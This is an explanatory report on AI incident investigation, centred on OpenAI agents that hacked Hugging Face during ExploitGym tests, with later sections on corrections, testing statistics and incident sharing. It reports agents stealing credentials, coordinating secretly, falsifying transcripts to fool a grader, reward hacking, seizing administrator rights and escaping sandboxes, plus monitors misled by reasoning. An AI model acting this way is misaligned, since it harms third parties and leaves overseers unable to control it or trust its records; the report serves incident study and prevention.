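The agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's software. They first extracted internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, and ran their first commands on a production machine at 16:07. They eventually ran commands on 41 production machines, took credentials for internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

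| Date | Event | OpenAI's response | Days until OpenAI made the link on July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Team sees message board and forbidden internet access | None described | 55 |
| June 27 | Alert about network scanning | Traced to a test that continued | 23 |
| July 5 | Security incident after the outage | Server rebuilt; tests resumed on July 7 | 15 |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | None, because OpenAI did not know | 9 |
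| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected | 4 |
| July 19 | Alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests the same day | 1 |

The June 27 alert came 14 days before the break-in, and the July 5 incident came six days before. Either would have left enough time to prevent the attack.

OpenAI finally discovered the attack on Hugging Face through an alert about a separate attempt by agents to take over OpenAI's own infrastructure. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

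OpenAI received that alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI has since adopted, responders would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

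The two companies discovered the connection by accident. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its investigation.

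A few days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data. OpenAI dates that inquiry to July 17, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on July 16. Neither account describes the companies exchanging technical evidence at that stage. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name in its logs, sharing it then could have saved about three days.

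Notification was much faster than detection. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the link and published its involvement on July 21.

### Containment until July 29

In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely. At first it also denied all test workloads outgoing network access, and it later removed the package server from the test environment. It also began rebuilding the infrastructure that the agents had compromised.

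Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family and locked its weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the research model and the models derived from it. On July 29, nine days after connecting the family to the attack, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had received little traffic. OpenAI does not explain how it missed this checkpoint, but an inventory of every running copy should have revealed it on the first day.

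The July 19 attack also showed that the clean-up after July 5 was incomplete. Agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used them to regain administrator rights over the package server without needing any connection to the earlier agents. Responders who remove an intruder's accounts therefore also have to search for what the intruder left behind and replace every key it could have copied.

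The same delay affected the evidence, because OpenAI did not copy the message board until July 20, a week after the attack and a day after agents had regained administrator rights over the server that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

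There is strong evidence that the agents mostly discussed difficult tasks. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those on the message board, compared with the roughly 22% expected if the agents had been equally likely to discuss any task. It is uncertain how many tasks were truly impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either that estimate is too high, or models have been getting correct answers to some impossible tasks by another route, such as cheating. In the second case, OpenAI's figure of 198 understates the number of impossible tasks.

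OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up and that those allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Because the company set the reasoning limits, this comparison is closer to an experiment than its other findings. But a longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the board, so the difference could come from a learned determination to succeed by any means or from having more opportunities.

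The third factor arose during training. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents training without this tool left notes in shared storage instead, and other agents inferred from the notes that they were not alone. Training then reinforced the cooperation. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

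OpenAI also found that training had rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to set the time of a post on a test website to a particular value, which the site's interface did not allow. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI's review found that probing of this kind became more common over a training run.

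These findings come mostly from searching past transcripts, including the models' chains of thought, with monitors that OpenAI improved after the attack. They show that the behaviour occurred in training and increased, but not how much each factor contributed, because OpenAI does not report removing the impossible tasks, or retraining the model without the rewarded shortcuts, and measuring the difference.

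The findings also weaken OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier. The scale of the attack was unusual, but blocked tasks, improvised message boards and rewards for getting around limits had all occurred in training before July. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

OpenAI's report explains much less about the company's own decisions than about the agents. It does not explain why the May observations led to no action, the reasoning behind the June 27 advice, or the conditions the tests had to meet before they could restart on July 7. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, but it has not yet published that review.

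### Two claims about prevention

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The technical report describes no test to support this claim, and OpenAI itself ran the later replay of the July activity.

Paging staff does not by itself stop the activity. The people who received the June 27 alert understood the activity quite well and still let it continue. The 30-minute rule is probably the bigger change since then. OpenAI's claim is about how early its staff would have been alerted, and the replay could not test what they would have done.

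OpenAI's second claim is that production settings, meaning the system prompt and surrounding software its customers use, can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. In one passage it attributes the result to the settings of ChatGPT, and in another to those of Codex. This experimental evidence is better than a search through old transcripts, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the number of runs nor the rate before the reduction. It also does not name the model it tested, although it had stopped all use of the research model on July 25.

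The missing numbers matter because they affect how many runs testers would need to check the reduction. If half of all runs compromised infrastructure under the test settings, a 100-fold reduction would leave one run in 200, and testers would need about 600 runs to check a rate that low.

A 100-fold reduction might not have prevented the attack either. About 700 agents took part, so an even cut would have left seven. One agent found the batch of Hugging Face tokens that the others used and also developed the first successful attack on Hugging Face's production systems. Seven agents might never have found one another, so the attack could have failed for lack of cooperation, but the ratio alone is not enough to tell. The reduction also does not make the next hacking test safe, because developers deliberately weaken the production safeguards for such tests.

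### Hugging Face's own investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but states that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company's detection system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had connected several signals and flagged the break-in. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

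The company also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. Safety filters also obstructed the analysis by Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters.

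Hugging Face followed its disclosure with a detailed technical timeline on July 27. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline covers roughly 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13, about four and a half days. The Decoder reports the same number of actions over two and a half days, which roughly matches the period from the first extraction of internal data on July 11 to the end of the timeline.

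By that measure, Hugging Face took about 58 hours, most of them over a weekend, to stop the agents after they entered its production systems. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

On July 16, Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data. According to the second account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, whose names and files suggest a link to hacking tests. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries.

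The two companies' accounts agree on the main facts but are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report. The strongest independent confirmation came on July 20, when the companies matched credentials and a storage account that each had obtained from its own evidence.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had planned a single two-day visit, from July 29 to July 31. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6 and again for August 15 and 16. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

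Their agreement covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. To check that this was enough, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but covered a little over 90% of the activity itself because parts of many transcripts were missing.

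About 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined quickly. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they took part because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

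Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers to the tasks. The investigators found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had a way to work out the flags. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, hoping to find a way to fool it.

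The agents were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. Hiding the answers more carefully would address theft of answers, but these agents already had the answers and attacked anyway. Removing impossible tasks and giving agents an accepted way to report that a task cannot be done would address the problem the investigators describe.

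Some agents risked ruining their own task by running experiments to give the other agents information. Several of them thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. Others set up programs to report on the grader after their own run had ended, although they could gain nothing from it. Investigators who assumed that agents act only for their own reward would have missed this risk.

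### The falsified transcripts

Because the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, they worked on ways to falsify them. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain faked tool calls, in which the record shows one command but a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

All the fakes Wijk and colleagues noticed were small trials like this one, and they found no case in which an agent had successfully erased an earlier part of its record. The true number of fakes may be higher, because careful fakes are harder to spot than crude ones and the automated search missed at least one case that they found by other means. In the cases they examined, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated grader, not people.

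OpenAI acknowledges the attempts in its report but states that none of those it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI was counting a different set of attempts, but OpenAI does not say whether either is the case.

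Investigators therefore cannot rely on transcripts alone and need tool logs that the agent could not reach.

### How independent the investigation was

The investigation covered only seven agreed questions. OpenAI had added the one about whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, although METR's July proposal had listed all three. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the later attack on its infrastructure, and the May observations fell outside the agreed dates. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI checked most of the decisions that let the attack happen.

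The investigators also had no access to the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the weights was a reasonable way to contain the model, but it prevented replays. The investigators could read the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack, but they could not rerun the situation with one element changed to see whether the agents still joined.

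The investigators had so much data that they had to use AI for much of the analysis. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, overlooked a large part of the data for one draft chart and reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

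Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that the model lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They could not have read so much material in six days without the model. A model from another developer would at least have been less likely to share the same biases, and people could have checked a random sample of its conclusions against the transcripts.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. In their summary statement, they say that OpenAI removed nothing else important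 to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

Critics argue that such an arrangement should not be called independent, because the investigators knew that a company unhappy with their work could refuse the next request. They add that a company that chooses the dates, the questions and the redactions can get credit for openness at little risk. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

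There are good replies to the criticism. OpenAI did not have to let anybody in, and it let the investigators return twice when they asked for more. Those visits increased their collection from about 285 selected transcripts to about 1,300, which substantially changed their understanding of the incident. The investigators published findings that do not flatter OpenAI, including the altered transcripts and the agents' knowledge that they were doing something wrong. They also described the limits of their work in enough detail for readers to judge it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a "major warning shot", so the arrangement did not prevent blunt comment afterwards.

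The investigation therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did between July 7 and 13 and the reasons they wrote down, but little about whether OpenAI's explanation of the training is right or whether its repairs will work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) similarly distinguishes the 91-page outside analysis of the key days from OpenAI's own account of what came before and after.

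### Who should investigate next time

Evidence about the incident was spread across several places. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack but not identify the attacker. OpenAI had the models and training records, but it also had a strong stake in the conclusions. The outside researchers had less of a stake but depended on OpenAI for every file.

The incident could also become a police matter. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, a self-spreading program that also escaped from an experiment. He also says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

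A criminal case could force a company to hand over evidence, but it would be an awkward way to find the cause. The law mainly covers intentional access. Robert Morris released his program on purpose, but no published account describes an OpenAI employee who intended the attack or knew of it while it was happening. The prospect of charges might also make staff less willing to explain why they let the test continue on June 27, which is one of the most useful things an investigator could learn.

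Some critics would prefer a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The board can demand evidence. The aircraft's manufacturer contributes technical knowledge but does not write the conclusions. The board looks for causes and leaves legal liability to the courts. An equivalent for AI would not have to negotiate dates or access, and it could compare incidents at different companies.

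A public body would also face difficulties, however. Few people can analyse the training of an advanced model, and most of them work or have worked for the companies under investigation. The body would need to protect model weights that foreign governments would like to steal. A company might also keep fewer records of its models' reasoning if every record could end up in a public report, unless the law required it to keep them.

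For now, every investigation depends on what the company agrees to, including those under METR's September 2026 agreement with Anthropic and the later assessments at OpenAI. Two conditions would fix the worst weaknesses of the July investigation without waiting for a new agency. The developer should keep a sealed, runnable copy of every model involved, which investigators can use on the developer's premises. When investigators and the developer disagree about a redaction, someone other than the developer should decide.

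## Correcting the cause, testing the fix and sharing the lessons

The retailer's investigators found seven conditions that together let the delivery agent leak customers' data. The retailer now has to decide which to change, show that the changes work and keep them in place. Other companies run similar agents, so it also has to decide whom to tell.

### Ranking corrections by how far they rely on the model

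Corrections differ in how much they rely on the model behaving as intended. The table starts with those that rely on it least, which work whatever the model does.

| Correction | For the delivery agent | What the model still has to do | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability or access | Its database account can read only the current customer's records | Nothing | Staff take over legitimate tasks that need the access |
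| Add an independent check | A program compares the orders in each email with the recipient | Nothing, if it cannot influence the check | Delays and wrongly blocked emails |
| Retrain the model | The provider trains it to distrust instructions in saved notes | Apply the lesson to cases unlike the training examples | Lost abilities, or a fault that is harder to see |
| Change the prompt | A new sentence states that only staff set policy | Follow the sentence in every run | Conflicts with other instructions |

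Removing access is the strongest correction because the agent cannot leak records it cannot read, but it also limits what the agent can do. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a GitHub project during a test, the UK AI Security Institute decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*. The institute had provided that access deliberately, so removing it presumably makes the evaluations less realistic.

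A blocked agent may also look for another route. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Agents therefore need a permitted way to give up. In replays of a break-in by one of its models, Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model always did so within four turns of losing its target, but in only 40% of replays that began later, when it was already debating whether the internet it could reach was real.

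A check is independent only if it doesn't rely on the model's own account of what it did. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads transcripts after a run would have caught Mythos 5 uploading a malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The retailer's email check is ordinary code, so persuasive text doesn't affect it, but it covers only email and would miss the same leak in a chat reply.

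Checks also block harmless work. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company claims the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

A prompt change is quick and easy, which makes it a good temporary measure. But when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits into replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped immediately in 90% of them if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a reminder at the start would have been many turns back by the time the model needed it.

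### When retraining hides the fault

Of these corrections, only retraining can improve behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 from the same point midway through training as the released model, but with more tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

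Such gains may not last. In another project, Anthropic had Claude devise training methods against ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy. The methods improved test results for all ten, including on tests Claude had not seen during development, without lowering the abilities the researchers measured. The researchers did not test whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer should repeat its tests after every later training stage.

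Retraining can also hide a fault without fixing it. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of runs and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80% of these, so it flags 4% of all runs. The developer penalises flagged runs during training, and the flagged share falls to 0.4%. The model may now cheat in only 0.5% of runs, or it may still cheat in 5% but write about it so rarely that the monitor catches only 8% of the cases. The developer can distinguish these possibilities by checking tool logs and the finished work, which show what the model did regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

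Because of this risk, developers try not to train on a model's chain of thought. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some training runs did so by accident. It also describes a reward meant to encourage honesty, which Claude Mythos Preview exploited by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February after seeing this and other signs of reward hacking. Developers should keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for measurement.

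### How many clean runs show that a fix works

The replay formula also shows how much a clean test proves. If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a clean test less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

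For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For the retailer's 20 clean conversations, this gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. To show that a rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean runs. If some runs fail, they need more:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
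| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | about 7,750 |

A failure rate of one in 1,000 may not be good enough. At 10,000 conversations a day, it allows ten failures a day. Showing that the system fails less than once a day would take 30,000 test runs without a failure.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, they need 3,750 clean runs instead of 3,000. Repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each also gives 3,000 runs, but they cover only 30 situations. If the fault depends on the situation, clean results from those runs show only that fewer than about 10% of situations trigger it.

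Trying several fixes weakens the evidence further. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs and a team tries ten fixes that do nothing, testing each with 3,000 runs. Each has a 5% chance of passing by showing no faults, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. A fix that passes after repeated attempts needs a second test on new cases.

Starting from the decision point saves runs here too. Suppose one conversation in 50 reaches the step where the agent decides whether to follow a saved note. If 60 continuations from that step contain no harmful choices, the rate of harmful choices there is probably below about 5%, or about one in 1,000 across all conversations. This estimate covers only that route to a leak, and the retailer has to know how often real conversations reach the step.

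### Test runs, real use and a staged return

More runs reduce the error due to chance, but they do not make a test more like real use. Anthropic tried Claude Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. With so many scenarios, chance could account for only about one percentage point, too little to explain the fall. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. They may behave better in general, or only when they suspect a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

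Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. In a simulated hacking exercise modelled on the summer's incidents, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in 82% of runs by Mythos 5 and in about a third of runs by two newer models. The testing program was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary exercise would produce.

A staged return to service tests the fix on real customers while limiting the damage if it fails. The retailer's agent could start by drafting replies for staff to send, then answer 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all of them. With 10,000 conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would appear about every ten days at the 1% stage. Reaching 3,000 conversations without a fault would take a month at 1% and three days at 10%. The email check helps at every stage because its log records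 the leaks it blocked. If the agent still attempts leaks, the correction to the model has failed, even though no data got out. The retailer should decide beforehand how many attempted leaks will send the agent back a stage. The check should stay in place after the full release, because an attacker can wait until then.

### Anthropic's changes of August 31, 2026

Anthropic published its corrections a month after disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic listed what it had paused and what it required before resuming:

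| Activity | Condition for resuming | Status on August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Partners commit to a set of safety practices | Resumed |
| Internal cybersecurity evaluations | A classifier blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person; high-risk tests move to stronger isolation | Resumed after a brief pause |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | A similar classifier, altered so that training does not teach the model to evade it | Most training resumed after several weeks |
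| Some remaining high-risk training tasks | Manual review, or a newer version of the classifier | Still paused |

The practices for partners combine several levels of the ranking. Test environments have no internet access by default, and partners verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, the model tries to break out under close supervision so that people can find the weak points. Partners also confirm that each task has a solution. A monitor ends any run that leaves its permitted scope. The prompt states limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the model has no access may be false.

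Some of the measures in the announcement predate the incidents. In April, Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

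Outsiders can check only part of this. Evaluation partners know whether their tests stopped and what they had to promise. But outsiders have only Anthropic's statements about the pauses in training, the share of faulty tasks and the performance of the classifier. In a September 2 letter, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs needed to judge its claim that production safeguards would have prevented the incidents. A week later, Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run and the results of testing its safeguards against the incidents. Outsiders can now check its account of that run, but not the status of the training pauses.

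Two outside reviews by METR, on related subjects, differed in how much evidence METR saw and how much it could publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore have to take more of the second review on trust, although it was better informed.

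### Reviewing without blame and closing the actions

In a blameless review, reviewers assume that people made sensible choices given what they knew, and look for what made a harmful choice seem sensible. They refer to staff by role and do not punish honest mistakes, so people have less reason to hide the details that a correction depends on. This protection does not cover deliberate harm or concealment.

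Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 resembles the result of such a review. The company built two versions of the model, one of them trained on early tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Staff had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazier and little evidence that they helped. Anthropic released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. An account that only named whoever approved the release would not have revealed that the tests could not distinguish the two versions.

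A blameless review can also let senior managers off lightly, since it is easy to describe any decision as reasonable at the time. Each finding therefore has to lead to an action, with an owner, a deadline and a test that somebody else can carry out. "Improve access controls" has no point at which anyone could call it finished. For the retailer's leak, the list might look like this:

| Action | Owner | Evidence needed to close it |
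|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's database access to the current customer | Database engineer | A test customer asks for a neighbour's order and the database refuses |
| Check each email against its recipient | Email team | The check blocks all 200 planted leaks and fewer than 1% of ordinary emails |
| Stop saving customers' text as standing notes | Agent's owner | A planted message leaves no note |
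| Send privacy questions to staff | Customer service manager | A planted question reaches a person within 15 minutes |
| Stop launch dates from widening access | Head of product | Security staff approve the permissions in the next two launches |

Someone who did not make the change should run the closing test and repeat it after three months, because a later update can restore an old permission. If managers decide not to carry out an action, one of them should sign a statement accepting the risk, and the list should mark the action as "risk accepted" instead of "done". After the next incident, staff can search the list to see whether an accepted risk led to it.

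### Where companies share incidents

Four arrangements collect incidents or related information across organisations:

| Arrangement | What it collects | Who can see it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm or near harm, which anyone can submit | Everyone | Events that never became public |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents and hazards found automatically in news articles | Everyone | Events that journalists did not cover |
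| MITRE ATLAS incident sharing | Attacks on AI systems, submitted by organisations | A trusted community, after MITRE anonymises the details | Malfunctions without an attacker |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Everyone outside the membership |

The AI Incident Database is the easiest to consult. In May it held 6,173 reports, gathered over eight years and reviewed by people (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Several reports can describe one incident. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour from recent months, many of them not public. Most of these cases are not known to have caused real-world harm, so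 the two figures are not directly comparable, but the public record evidently holds only a small part of what developers see.

The count cannot show whether AI is getting safer either. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which cause less harm per mile as they improve but can still have more accidents in total because more of them are on the road. To measure safety, an incident database would need figures on how much people use each kind of system, and companies seldom publish those.

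The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of companies that develop the most advanced models, set up confidential channels because members may tell one another things they would not publish. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the information covered, such as techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting and warns governments against rules that would accidentally require companies to report a finding because they had shared it. Its members would bear that duty, but the warning is reasonable because a company's lawyers could respond by stopping the sharing. Outsiders cannot tell how much the members share.

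A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would include smaller companies and near misses. A group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed it in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The draft calls for confidential reports, prompt notice to affected organisations and governance that no single vendor controls.

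Arrangements built around large developers can miss harm from freely available models, because no operator watches their transcripts. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that these models and the agents built on them need independent incident reporting too. They cite work at the University of Toronto showing that models anyone can run locally could power a self-spreading program that adapts to each device.

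Even a complete collection would be of limited use if the reports were poor. At the NIST workshop in May 2026, Turri, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, named three obstacles to documenting AI incidents. Failures depend heavily on where an organisation uses the system. Faults can enter at many points, including retraining and the response to an earlier incident. The behaviour that witnesses see often does not reveal its cause. Turri proposed a mandatory, federally supervised repository of first-hand reports that somebody can investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Turri's slides include no data on how often current reports fall short.

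### Learning against liability

A frank incident report helps other companies avoid the same mistake, but can also help a victim's lawyer or a regulator prove fault. McGregor considers this double use the main political difficulty in collecting reports of accidents and malfunctions. Collecting reports of security incidents is commercially easier, because companies already cooperate against attackers. McGregor adds that governments have their own reasons to collect reports of failures, because they use AI systems widely.

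Aviation deals with the conflict through protected reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report errors and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who wrote them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If somebody reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty.

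On October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited aviation in proposing a small international pilot program for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong said businesses and governments also experience failures and near misses that existing rules don't require them to report, and suggested that countries start by agreeing on common categories.

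There are good reasons not to copy the aviation system for AI companies. It mainly protects individuals, and a pilot who makes an error is usually on board the aircraft. An AI developer is a company that can profit from moving fast while strangers bear the harm, and fear of lawsuits is one of the few pressures on it to be careful. Aviation also has licences, inspections, mandatory accident reports and a public investigator, so voluntary reports supplement strict supervision. AI companies are supervised much less. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent incidents only from researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers themselves, although several jurisdictions already require incident reports.

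Removing names would also do little to hide which AI company a report is about. Thousands of pilots can make the same mistake at the same kind of airport, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a description of the Hugging Face attack without names would still identify OpenAI. A company might also file a report mainly to keep its contents out of court, which could leave the people it harmed without evidence.

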